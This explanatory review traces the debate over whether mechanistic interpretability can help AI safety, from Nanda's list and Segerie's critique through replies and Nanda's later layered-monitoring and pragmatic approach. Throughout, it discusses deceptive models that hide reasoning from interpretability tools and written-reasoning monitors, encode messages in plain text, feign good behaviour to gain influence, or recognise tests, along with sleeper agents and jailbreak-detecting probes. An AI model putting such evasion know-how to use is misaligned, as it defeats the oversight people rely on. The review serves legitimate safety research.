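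### Whether audits produce wins

Nanda preferred to use interpretability tools to audit a finished model, which has had no feedback on its internals, rather than during training. He compared the model's position to knowing that sophisticated aliens are reading your mind but having no idea how to hide a thought from them. One commenter thought this was backwards, and that a very capable AI facing human tools would be more like an adult whose mind is being read by five-year-olds.

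Others in Nanda's discussion group preferred to use the tools during training. They thought a deceptive model might learn to follow stored plans without thinking about them, so an auditor would find no deceptive thought behind a harmful action. Using the tools in training might prevent this, because a model has to deceive clumsily before it can deceive well, and the tools can catch clumsy deception. The general worry is that training a model to satisfy a tool can teach it to evade the tool.

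Rohin Shah also preferred training, but mainly because auditing lacked "a great story for wins". He argued that a safe model would have been safe without the audit, and that if a careful developer holds back a dangerous one, somebody else releases a similar model. Another commenter expected at least one developer to release any flawed model that was useful enough, and gave the example of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. It was gradually reaching the public even though it tended to show nurses as women and chief executives as men.

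Shah saw one way an audit could help, by convincing other people and so gaining time. This works only if people were uncertain about the danger, the evidence convinces most of them, and the extra time makes a difference. Using a tool in training has only two conditions, that the model would otherwise have become deceptive and that the tool prevents this. Shah acknowledged that the probabilities of the conditions matter as well as their number. Three independent conditions that each have a one-in-two chance of holding are more likely to all hold (12.5 per cent) than two that each have a one-in-three chance (11 per cent).

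The argument that audits cannot lead to a good outcome also assumes that other developers will behave as before. A commenter replied that they might not if, for example, every major developer used the tools or took a rival's warning seriously, and Shah agreed. In March 2023 he added that his original comment had undersold auditing, because rivals who know that a developer audits its models thoroughly may worry less about what it will release, and so feel less need to race. He had no strong opinion on how such effects would play out, but thought they seemed important. If he is right, even auditing a safe model, which his first argument treated as making no difference, could reduce risk.

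Charlie Steiner, whom Segerie quotes alongside Shah, argued that an audit directly helps only developers who can understand and repair what they find. A newly trained model is likely to repeat the same mistake, so training again is not like flipping a coin again. Suppose half of all attempts produce a dangerous model and the audit always detects it. If the attempts were independent, a developer who made five would get at least one safe model about 97 per cent of the time. If a single cause that nobody understands determines the result of every attempt, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

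Steiner therefore saw auditing as quality control for developers who already have good reason to expect their model to be safe. It would work poorly for moderately skilled developers, who might find a fault but be unable to correct it. They could still refuse to release the model, but then Shah's original objection applies.

Shah suggested that developers use one interpretability method during training and keep a different one, such as tracing circuits, for a final audit. Auditors would then have a tool that the model had never been trained against.

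### Shorter lists from 2023 onwards

*Three ways interpretability could be impactful* (2023) began as a response to Segerie, who gave feedback on the draft. It reduces the case to three uses, named after the datasets that engineers use to fit a model (the training set), choose between versions (the validation set) and run a final check (the test set).

- *Training set:* developers reward a model for simple internal computation, or for internal reasoning that matches the reasoning it writes down.
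- *Validation set:* researchers study what safety methods actually do to models, and how machine learning works in general, before they have a possibly dangerous model to test.
- *Test set:* before release, investigators find inputs that seem to bring out a new ability. They then study some of the computation to see whether the model has learned the task or learned to produce convincing false answers.

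The final-checks category combines Nanda's two main auditing entries, and the validation category covers most of his entries on prediction and general research. Regulation, culture and knowledge extraction have no category of their own. The training category ranks lowest because developers have many other ways to shape a model, including human feedback. This ranking puts *Three ways interpretability could be impactful* closer to Nanda than to Shah. The paper also makes a concession missing from Nanda's list: testing models for dangerous capabilities is probably a better choice than interpretability for someone new to alignment research.

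*Impact stories for model internals*, from September 2023, has 11 entries. It keeps microscope AI and eliciting latent knowledge, combines the main auditing entries and puts most of the predictive ones under scientific understanding. It drops the separate entries for norms, regulation and cooperation between developers. It also keeps the argument that researchers could make people aware of AI risk by showing how little they understand current models, though visible progress in interpretability might instead make people feel safer than they are.

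Its main additions are uses that may need little or no human understanding. In mechanistic anomaly detection, a monitor flags an answer that a model reached by an unusual internal route. For example, a model that usually answers honestly may once choose an answer because people will like it. Somebody can then check the flagged answer before acting on it, without the monitor having to identify the reason for the difference. Relaxed adversarial training is for cases where researchers can't construct an input that makes a model misbehave. They instead look for a description of a situation in which it plausibly would, and train against that. Model internals could help them describe the situation and judge how the model would respond.

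Participants in the workshop behind this list mostly disagreed about which use mattered most. Of the few people who gave feedback beforehand, one favoured the scientific study of threats, another editing models and a third auditing. Participants were most excited about auditing, removing unwanted knowledge, anomaly detection, eliciting latent knowledge and general scientific understanding.

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a successor list of theories of impact, choosing ones that do not require near-complete understanding. The team wanted to find out why a model had taken a particular harmful action, help other safety methods where they were weak, and monitor models well enough to prevent severe harm. It also called using model internals to influence training an exciting new area, although Nanda had been sceptical of that in 2022. The team still expected any such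 method to break under enough training pressure, and was most hopeful about gently steering a model towards one solution over another.

Nanda reviewed the 2022 list after Segerie's critique and thought the list's main point still stood, that interpretability can help in several ways, even though some matter much more than others. Having several routes helps less if they would all fail for the same reason. Nanda went back and forth on whether researchers should think about theories of impact day to day or simply do good science and pursue useful results that are easy to get. Either way, he thought it better to keep several routes in mind than to plan backwards from a single fragile one.

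## The 2023 case against almost every theory of impact

Segerie wanted researchers to plan backwards, from the ways AI could cause a catastrophe to the work that would prevent it, and then look for weak steps in the plan. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he applied this method to nearly every entry on Nanda's list and to several other ideas about where the field might lead. He taught interpretability in his AI safety courses and felt he had steered too many people towards it.

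He warned at the start that he had deliberately overstated his claims so that readers could dispute precise points. He also admitted that nobody held some of the ideas he attacked, but said he needed them to explain the difficulties. He apologised for the resulting hostile tone and said that some people should continue the research. He mostly objected to how much of a small field's money and talent went into interpretability, although several of his claims, read literally, would leave little reason for anyone to work on it.

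### Could simpler methods do the same job?

Segerie's broadest claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He suspected that Redwood Research had stopped its interpretability work for this reason. For many of the theories on Nanda's list, he named an approach he thought was more direct.

| Aim on Nanda's list | Segerie's more direct route |
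|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model | Question the model and study its answers, as auditors already did |
| Better human feedback | Reward each step of a model's reasoning, or use other forms of oversight that need no internals |
| Cooperation between developers | Governance work and outreach to experts |
| Norms and regulation | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| A better-informed machine learning culture | Interviews, outreach, standards and benchmarks |

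Interpretability had not helped anyone find jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. In 2023 *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported attacks that worked on leading models, and the researchers had found them without needing to interpret the models' internals. Segerie thought the AI safety community would have been wildly excited by the same result from an interpretability team. He also cited a survey that asked experts about 50 possible safety practices for AI companies, none of which mentioned interpretability.

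He then went through some of the field's most admired papers. In one from 2018, researchers marked the trees in a network's generated pictures of churches and found the units most responsible for those areas. When they switched those units off, the trees disappeared. But the method starts from something visible in the output, so researchers couldn't use it to find the cause of a deception they hadn't already detected. This is a good argument against any method that begins with a known fault, but it is weaker against sparse autoencoders, which don't need to start from one.

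In another of the papers, Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for directions in a language model's activity that predict whether a statement is true. Segerie objected that the method barely beat the model's ordinary next-word predictions, that models did much better when they reasoned in writing, and that the researchers had not tried simply training the model further on the task.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied that Segerie had listed alternatives without showing that they were valuable. For example, Segerie wrote, without giving an argument, that two makers of educational videos had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. Segerie conceded that he had not made the positive case for governance and coordination, and hoped to do so in a later post. His broadest claim, "better without it", is therefore not fully supported. Testing it means trying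 interpretability and the alternative on the same task, separately for each aim, and he cited few cases where anyone had done this.

### Explanations after the fact

Nanda hoped that interpretability would help people predict future systems, but Segerie thought it mostly explained things people had already noticed. Besides induction heads, he cited grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts getting new ones right. Researchers saw this in test results and only then looked inside the network. Segerie asked readers for a counterexample. He also recalled that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could not spell the words in its pictures, but that another image generator, Imagen, could two months later. Nobody had used interpretability to find out whether the problem would last. He suggested that anyone curious about future systems would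 learn more from recent conference papers than from interpretability.

One commenter replied that nobody expects today's tools to predict anything. The hope is that researchers who had fully reverse engineered GPT-4 could predict how much further such models would improve, and how fast. This answers the objection only by making the benefit depend on a level of understanding the field may never reach. The commenter also thought such knowledge would be very dangerous if it spread.

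Several people cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and by altering that representation they showed that the model used it to make its predictions. One commenter called this the most striking result in interpretability, because most theories of deep learning would not predict it. Another thought it showed that language models may be more capable than they seem. Segerie liked it as teaching material but asked whether the model's skill at Othello wasn't already enough evidence. Skill alone isn't enough, since a model might predict moves well from memorised patterns. But the finding explained a model that already existed, so it was not a counterexample to his claim.

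In the comments, one person applied Segerie's "better without it" argument to understanding itself. The commenter thought that researchers who want a theory of deep learning should work on the theory directly and use interpretability to find out where it fails. One example was the neural tangent kernel, a simplified mathematical account of how networks train. Ngo doubted that such theories could explain much by themselves, because they include little about the real-world data that networks learn from.

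### Auditing for deception

In September 2023 Segerie debated Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, before an audience. According to the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the moderator asked Segerie to begin with his strongest argument, and he argued that auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach.

Nanda had thought that looking at random parts of a model might uncover something, but Segerie did not see how. Researchers had mapped how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and nothing about deception followed from that work. To show how far the field had to go, he used the scale of eight increasingly demanding levels of tools in Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. Segerie thought only levels 7 and 8 offered some means of combating deception. He put the field at level 2 and said it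 had already had negative results at level 4. The levels describe what tools would need to do, so reaching level 2 does not mean the field is a quarter of the way there. Hubinger had written that any tool able to withstand a deceptive model would be extremely difficult to build.

An auditor may also find no active scheming, however good the tools, in a model that would seize power if it could. Segerie quoted an argument of Hubinger's about a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle because it has never been near one. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may similarly have no plan for doing so, and still take the chance when it comes. Until then, it might behave well under supervision only because it has concluded that this is usually a good way to gain influence.

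Segerie added some older objections, not all of which he fully accepted. An advanced AI might think in concepts that humans lack, or keep part of its reasoning outside the network. If a model works by looking up and following recipes in a book, for example, even a perfect account of the network won't reveal the recipes. He thought that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting. He also proposed studying small models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and watching for the preconditions of deception, such as long-term goals and a model's awareness of its own situation.

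This part irritated Ngo. He called the line about random parts of a model one of several "weird strawmen", and complained that much of the post had the form "I don't see how X". He argued that nobody sees how to do something until somebody invents a technique for it. His wider defence of research without a stated payoff applies to more than deception. His description of the post's style is fair, but the same argument could defend any research programme, including one that never works. Another commenter thought Ngo was defending the general idea of understanding networks, which few people dispute, while Segerie was criticising what the field had produced.

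Hubinger gave a more specific reply in a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He said Segerie had quoted his doubts about interpretability but left out his view that the other methods were harder still. He argued that experiments on deceptive models can teach people about deception without giving them a way to discourage it. He also doubted that monitoring a model's written reasoning would work, because the model need not write its deception down in any legible form. If it did, and developers trained it to stop, it might get better at hiding the deception. Interpretability, he thought, might let developers select for the kinds of thinking they want, though Nanda's worry about using such tools in training applies here too. Hubinger and Segerie both thought that making interpretability work was extremely hard, but they disagreed about whether other methods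 were easier.

Dmitry Vaintrob took on the case as a whole in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He restated it as three general objections:

- A sophisticated enough model can hide its deception from any tool.
- Explaining everything in a model is too hard and too expensive.
- Progress is too slow to be ready before very powerful AI.

Vaintrob accepted that someone could, in principle, build a small model whose deception no detector could find. But he saw no reason to expect the programs that networks learn in ordinary training to be as well hidden as a deliberately encrypted one. He compared this to software, where engineers prove things about the behavior of many programs in real use, even though nobody can do so for an arbitrary program.

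He also accepted that explaining every neuron in a model was neither likely nor desirable. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in the steel, because small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour only through a few well-understood quantities such as heat and strain. If networks also separate into scales this way, deception would be a large-scale process. Perhaps only a few such processes are active on any one word, and a monitor could check them with little computation.

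Vaintrob sympathised most with the objection about time. He thought it very likely that strange and powerful AI would arrive before even messy methods of tracking deception. He did not consider any of his hopeful stories more than 50 per cent likely, and offered them only to show that interpretability could work, which is enough to refute a claim that it never will. However, Vaintrob concluded that *some* fundamental interpretability research was needed, which Segerie had already said.

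### No agreed end point

Segerie was most confident in his attack on enumerative safety. He argued that no feature is dangerous in itself, since a feature for guns may only let a model recognise them, and that dangerous abilities such as hacking come from many features interacting with each other and the outside world. He added that researchers had no settled definition of a feature and that, because of superposition, they would have to check far more directions than any computer could handle.

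He thought no better of full reverse engineering, because nobody had said what the finished product would be. If it were readable code that did what GPT-4 does, anyone could improve the code, perhaps with dangerous results. If it were an explanation in plain words, he could not tell whether it should cover each word, each sentence or each paragraph. A map of the model's abilities might show that it can hack, but ordinary tests show that too. He was also struck by how hard even simple cases were. Researchers at Redwood had refined their explanation of one behaviour in a two-layer model four times to recover 86 per cent of the loss, and did not expect to reach a version that people could fully understand.

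Segerie was less critical of two narrower aims. The first was to find the part of a model that holds its goal and replace that goal with a better one, without having to understand the rest of the model. He called this promising, but doubted that steering vectors added much to careful prompting or would be reliable against deception. The second was a form of relaxed adversarial training in which researchers disturb a model's internal activity directly instead of searching for an input that makes it misbehave. This was the only end goal that excited him, but he noted that the method has many settings to get right, and that developers can't safely experiment with them on a powerful model that may already be deceptive. One reader considering a move into interpretability said the post had mostly failed to put them off, because their own plan resembled the goal-replacement idea and Segerie had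 hardly criticised it.

Segerie also thought researchers expected too many things from one method. He argued that it is hard to pursue several objectives at once, so people who want better cooperation, for example, should work on cooperation. This objection applies to a single project that its researchers justify with half of Nanda's list, but less to a field in which different people pursue different uses. Nanda had never suggested that one project should serve all of them.

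Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a different account of why the uses were so varied. Segerie had asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what their interpretability teams expected to achieve. Speaking only for himself, Shah described the work as mainly a bet on new abilities that later safety techniques could use. He gave some examples:

- Two AI systems that debate a question could criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments.
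- Testers could find the considerations that a model's answer depends on, and use them to build situations in which it would go wrong.
- After a near miss, investigators could find out whether the model had been deceiving anyone or had just lacked a fact.

Shah thought nobody could predict which abilities several more years of work would produce, so he did not try to trace a path from current experiments to each of these. He wanted researchers to try their tools on practical tasks. He didn't expect the tools to beat other methods yet, but researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at the task and discover their mistake.

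Shah mentioned, as an early example, a Redwood project that Segerie had also examined. Redwood trained a classifier to detect descriptions of injuries. People looked for its mistakes using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected its output, and Redwood then trained the classifier further on those mistakes. On ordinary text, the share of injuries it missed fell from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent. But finding a new mistake with the tool still took only 26 minutes, up from 13 before this training. Segerie counted this as a negative result. Shah saw the highlighting as a crude version of an ability that more detailed interpretability might make far more useful.

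Segerie replied that the bet made sense but was a poor use of DeepMind's few safety researchers. He thought they should use the company's prestige to write papers that help governments and companies coordinate, and leave interpretability to people outside the big laboratories.

### Faster capabilities and false assurance

Interpretability might even do harm, because knowing how networks represent information could help developers build more capable models. Segerie expected it to help them more than it helped safety researchers, since capabilities are much easier to measure than safety. He said that work on induction heads had already led to better model designs. He also pointed to the "logit lens", a way of reading a model's provisional guess at the next word from its middle layers, and said its practical use so far was to make models run faster. This evidence was thin, since the person he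 quoted about model designs knew of only two such papers, both from one laboratory, and the paper on speed used a similar method without citing the logit lens. Segerie nevertheless concluded that once interpretability becomes useful, its results will be too dangerous to publish.

He also worried that interpretability would make people feel safer than they are. After spending five hours on the mechanics of induction heads, he had been convinced that he understood far more than before, but he no longer believed this. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had shown that most methods of highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network were misleading. He also suspected that some safety research at the big companies mainly served to make their other work look legitimate.

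Ngo rejected this kind of argument about harm. He said that holding back useful work because others may misuse it can be right in theory, but in practice it tends to sacrifice good work for the sake of perfection.

Shah asked whether Segerie was being consistent. Segerie had objected that interpretability could help advance capabilities, and that training a model against a tool teaches it to fool the tool. Both objections apply to almost any technique for building safer models, so anyone who accepts them should reject most alignment research too. Shah suggested that an honest title would have been "against almost every theory of impact of *alignment*". Segerie more or less agreed. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance, and had chosen interpretability as a narrow topic for practising his writing. A good part of his case therefore applies to alignment research in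 general, and someone who thinks that research is worth doing can set that part aside.

### Where junior researchers go

In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, were about interpretability. Segerie also reported that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Interpretability places in a well-known mentoring programme were, he said, among the hardest to get, and many applicants were rejected and became discouraged. He thought the field attracted people with a background in mathematics or machine learning who wanted to use their skills without asking much about the purpose.

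The person who ran that round of ARENA objected to the use of its figures, saying that the final projects were there to teach engineering and teamwork and that the organisers had not originally meant to push safety-specific topics. During the course, some participants had become more favourable to interpretability and others less, but they had much more consistently become favourable to technical safety research in general. The organiser's alternative to interpretability had been a career in finance. The organiser conceded that the programme might have leaned too far towards interpretability.

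Segerie's figures show what newcomers were drawn to, but his complaint is only right if they would otherwise have done something more useful. Several commenters doubted this. Interpretability experiments give quick feedback and suit people trained in machine learning, who may not do good work on a problem that bores them. Some might have left AI safety altogether. Even so, Segerie's opponents agreed with this complaint more than with his other claims. Ngo, who disagreed with most of the post, thought the numbers showed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

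### Prevention and coordination

Segerie would have preferred that nobody need to look inside a model. He did not think a network could plan a takeover within a single step of computation, so he expected that the first models with human-level abilities would have to write out their reasoning, which people could read. Fabien Roger, who had set out a version of this idea under the name "translucent thoughts", gave it a 20 per cent chance. Segerie gave it about 60 per cent and wanted developers and regulators to make it more likely, for example by training models to reason in small steps and preventing them from hiding messages in ordinary text.

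He also liked "cognitive emulation", an approach associated with the company Conjecture. As he understood it, developers would build something like GPT-4 out of several weaker models that pass each other messages in plain English, so that anyone could read them. But he expected it to be an engineering nightmare that nobody would adopt.

Hubinger's doubts about written reasoning apply here as well, and one commenter added that messages in plain English might contain a code. Hubinger also named a theory of impact that Segerie had missed. He thought interpretability would probably be needed to build good safety evaluations, which seemed likely to become the main tool of AI governance. If so, one of the alternatives Segerie favoured depends on the research he wanted people to leave.

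Finally, he argued that even complete success at interpretability would not be enough. People understand exactly how nuclear weapons work and are still in danger from them. By his estimate, at least half the risks on a list from the Center for AI Safety did not directly involve deception, which was interpretability's main target. He argued that humanity survives with enough coordination, whereas no amount of interpretability guarantees survival. The contrast is real, but it concerns the most that each could achieve, so a researcher can't use it to judge whether another year spent on coordination would achieve more than another year spent on interpretability.

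Ngo answered that developers can make a network safe by design only if they understand how it works inside. He also thought most research on coordination was shallow, in that it helps people act now but doesn't help them learn how to do better later. Another commenter accused Ngo of using "understanding" in two senses. A complete theory of superconductors would not by itself be enough to manufacture a cheap one, and manufacturers can make progress without the theory. Explaining a network's mechanisms and designing a safe network could likewise be separate, hard problems.

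### What Segerie kept and what he withdrew

Around New Year 2025, Segerie reviewed *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* claim by claim and estimated a range for how likely each claim was to be right. He was still very happy to have written it, though he now thought some of it was incorrect.

| Outcome | Claim from 2023 | Chance it was right | Segerie's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
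| Kept | Interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems | Over 90% | He knew of no reliable prediction since |
| Kept | Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% | The 2022 map of GPT-2 small was still roughly the best circuit |
| Kept | Junior researchers should spread out more | Over 90% | Training programmes had broadened, which pleased him |
| Kept | Enough coordination would prevent disaster, and interpretability has no such threshold | Over 90% | Unchanged |
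| Kept | Interpretability creates a false sense of control | 70–90% | Some people had taken sparse autoencoders to mean that the problem was solved |
| Softened | Other methods do the same jobs better | 30–70% | Still basically right, but perhaps not in future |
| Softened | Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | Too strong; auditing without interpretability is "currently much simpler" |
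| Softened | The field pursues too many aims at once | 30–70% | Less important than he had thought |
| Softened | Nobody can list a model's features | 30–70% | Perhaps wrong, since sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected |
| Softened | Steering a model is little more than prompting | 30–70% | Overconfident |
| Largely withdrawn | Successful interpretability could do harm by helping capabilities | 10–30% | Probably wrong |
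| Withdrawn | Useful results will be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Useful sparse autoencoders would probably add little to capabilities |

Segerie retreated most on capabilities. He had noticed that removing an ability with interpretability seemed easier than adding one, and that the field had not significantly boosted capabilities so far. But he would not have been very surprised if interpretability one day led to a new kind of model that learns from much less data.

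He marked his broadest claim, "better without it", as uncertain, which is a little odd because he also called it basically right and could not name a single mechanistic technique that beat older methods on a realistic task, apart from tasks that are themselves about interpretability. His uncertainty seems to be about the future. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders a few months later fit his view of mechanistic tools. But the simple probes that did better also read a model's internals, so the results do not support ignoring internals.

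Segerie himself had come to think better of probes. Anthropic had shown that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a certain trigger. The result surprised him, though he wanted to know whether it would hold for a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He now saw better control of models as a plausible theory of impact, and admitted that he had been too dismissive of understanding them. He still thought that company safety policies and tests of dangerous capabilities had reduced risk more than interpretability.

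### What Casper, Hendrycks and Hiscott add

Before writing, Segerie reread *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) by Stephen Casper, who judged the field by its practical usefulness. In Segerie's summary, Casper complained that its methods rely too heavily on human effort, that researchers rarely combine them, and that they choose examples that happen to work. Engineers hardly used these methods. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, filtered out unacceptable pictures by simply measuring how close each one came to a list of forbidden concepts. Casper blamed a lack of engineering rigour, which researchers can correct. Segerie noted that some had begun to do so, with methods such as activation patching, but suspected that the deeper problem was that the field lacked a sensible goal. At least one developer, Anthropic, has since made regular use of interpretability.

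A related view is that AI is an engineering discipline that should be guided by results, because "understanding" is too vague an aim. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford web page, treats the milder version of this view as a reasonable warning against investing too much, but suggests that people who hold it should still hope somebody tries the opposite approach.

Segerie had advised anyone choosing a project to ask what Dan Hendrycks would do. Two years later, Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott published a critique of the field, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that no part has. They compare this to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following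 molecules. They also argue that people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it, and that there may be no explanation of a network's choices that a human could grasp.

They also argue that a short explanation of a leading model must leave things out, because the model's weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, somebody could presumably build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify a whole model from a summary, but less so for someone with a narrow question about one behaviour. Even the ambitious programme doesn't need a short summary, since Greenblatt's picture of success allowed for a very long one.

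Much of the critique concerns the field's record, and Hendrycks and Hiscott give examples that Segerie did not use. In 2021 researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, and found a convincing pattern. When they repeated the search on a different collection of text, the pattern vanished and a different kind of sentence activated the neuron most. In 2023 DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The parts it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts must have been involved. These failures are more informative than general pessimism because they show how an explanation can look right on the data that suggested it and fail elsewhere. Researchers can guard against this by testing each explanation on new data.

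Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to start at a higher level, with patterns of activity across many neurons. They call this representation engineering, and say it has already made models more honest and harder to attack. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he is partly comparing a rival's method with his own. It also has much in common with the field it would replace, since it finds and changes directions in a model's activity, much as probes and steering vectors do.

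One reader of the article described an experiment that used both approaches. The reader's team had trained a small Llama model on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and used sparse autoencoders to find 15 features specific to that training. When the team removed the features one at a time, 13 of the removals hardly changed the model's predictions, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. The team then grouped features that tended to be active together. Three of the five groups each had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature.

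## The modest case for auditing, debugging and measurable tasks

Neel Nanda, whose list Segerie set out to refute, came to share some of the critics' pessimism. In May 2025, a month after Amodei described the hope of an accurate MRI for AI models, Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deception in advanced AI. He had once believed interpretability was the only realistic way to do so.

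Nanda gave up the argument that a deceptive model can fake its answers much more easily than its internal activity. He agreed that tests of behaviour are badly flawed, but objected that people don't hold interpretability to the same strict standard. He took "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he did not expect either approach to achieve that for a system far smarter than people.

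Most of Nanda's reasons concern how little an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. The tools miss some features and mislabel others, and nobody has a true account of a model's workings to check them against. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he wasn't sure. He also couldn't say whether auditors would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before clearing it. He was more hopeful about finding evidence that a model is misaligned. He admitted that he was forecasting decades of research, and that large numbers of AI researchers might find methods he could not foresee.

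Nanda also thought people underrated black-box methods. Developers can have a second model read the first one's written reasoning, or they can edit that reasoning so that the first model continues as if it had already ruled out being in a test. They can also ask many copies of the model the same question, without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistent answers.

### Several imperfect layers

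Nanda proposes combining several unreliable methods that fail in different cases, rather than seeking one reliable method. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches 90 per cent of harmful actions, and a probe catches 70 per cent. If their failures are independent, only 3 per cent of harmful actions go undetected. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 10 per cent go undetected and the probe adds nothing. Catching 99.9 per cent of harmful actions would take the monitor and four such probes, all failing independently, but probes on the same model are unlikely to do so.

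The share of harmful actions caught also depends on how developers combine the layers. Probes cost very little because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, so Nanda suggested running them first and using a more expensive check only on what they flag. This saves money, but the system then catches only what both layers catch, which is 63 per cent in the example. Developers would therefore want a probe with a low threshold for flagging. A probe that caught 99 per cent of harmful actions while flagging 5 per cent of all traffic would let the system catch 89 per cent, for about a twentieth of the cost of running the expensive check on everything.

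Some evidence suggests that probes fail in different cases from a model's own safeguards. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when a jailbreak persuades a model to help with something harmful, the model often still represents the request as harmful. The jailbreak only stops that representation from leading to a refusal, so a probe that reads an earlier part of the model can still flag the request. His team's probes did very well on jailbreaks absent from their training data. He warned people not to be too impressed, because attackers had not yet had much chance to try to fool such probes.

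Interpretability could also improve the other layers. For example, researchers might steer a model to suppress its internal representation of being tested. After a strange incident, investigators could use interpretability tools to find possible explanations and check them by other means, so the tools would not have to be fully trustworthy. Nanda thought such uses would justify the investment even if none of them worked on superintelligent systems, because less advanced systems could still be very dangerous. But he said interpretability was probably not his first choice even for the less advanced systems, since monitoring their written reasoning looked like an easier way to improve safety.

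In the interview he said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability is "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it is "a medium big deal". Early in his career he had studied a small network that added numbers the way hours add up on a clock, and found that it had learned an elegant method using Fourier transforms. He hoped that researchers might understand everything important in larger models too. By 2025 he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to rule out deception. He didn't think anything else could rule it out either, just as no one can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them.

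This change affects which projects look sensible, but it does not by itself mean that the field deserves less money. A 5 per cent chance of a benefit worth 100 has the same average value as a 50 per cent chance of one worth 10. But someone betting on a rare large success can accept years without a useful result, whereas someone expecting moderate successes should want to see them along the way.

### From a goal to a measurable task

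In December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this outlook into a way of choosing research, which they called pragmatic interpretability. Their goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to go well. A focused project follows these steps:

1. Researchers state a theory of change for how the work would help AGI go well.
2. They choose an intermediate goal along that route, which the team calls a "North Star". It usually concerns future models, so nobody can test it directly yet.
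3. They choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. A good one is a task where success would really convince them that they were closer to the intermediate goal.
4. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probes and steering vectors.
5. They develop a new method only if those fail, and compare it with them.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this approach in a project that the team supervised. Their theory of change was that developers need better control over fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour. The training data may contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a capable model may notice hints that it is in a training exercise. If every example of good behaviour comes with such hints, the data fit "behave well" and "behave well during exercises" equally well.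 The intermediate goal was to control which lesson a model learns when the cue cannot be removed. For the proxy task, the researchers fine-tuned a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data.

Several ideas failed, including one that removed the unwanted concept from the training updates. The method that worked removes it from the model's activity during fine-tuning. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the method replaces the activity x with

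x′ = x − (v·x)v

which deletes the part of x that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The researchers could remove several directions in the same way.

A toy calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a model's caution is w₁a + w₂b, where a is 1 for a dangerous request, b is 1 if there are hints of an exercise, and each is 0 otherwise. In the training data, the hints appear with every dangerous request and with no others. The training target is a caution of 1 on dangerous requests, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally.

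| Training method | Weight on danger (w₁) | Weight on hints (w₂) | Caution in an exercise | Caution when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hints removed from the activity during training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions look the same during exercises. Only the second one is fully cautious afterwards.

Casademunt and Juang used the method to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. But researchers have to know which concept to remove and where the model represents it. If the model also represents the concept along other directions, it can still learn from those. Nanda's team also regards better training data as a very strong competitor to the method. The method is therefore most promising where better data is hard to get, as with models that recognise artificial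 situations.

Some projects begin with curiosity instead of a task. The team wants these to start in a setting that resembles important aspects of future AI, such as real cases of misbehaviour, and to have a time limit, ideally two weeks. When the time is up, researchers look for an objective task that confirms what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once before dropping the project. The team doesn't count evidence stated only in interpretability's own terms. For example, a feature whose label mentions testing is weaker evidence than a steering vector that changes how often a model blackmails someone.

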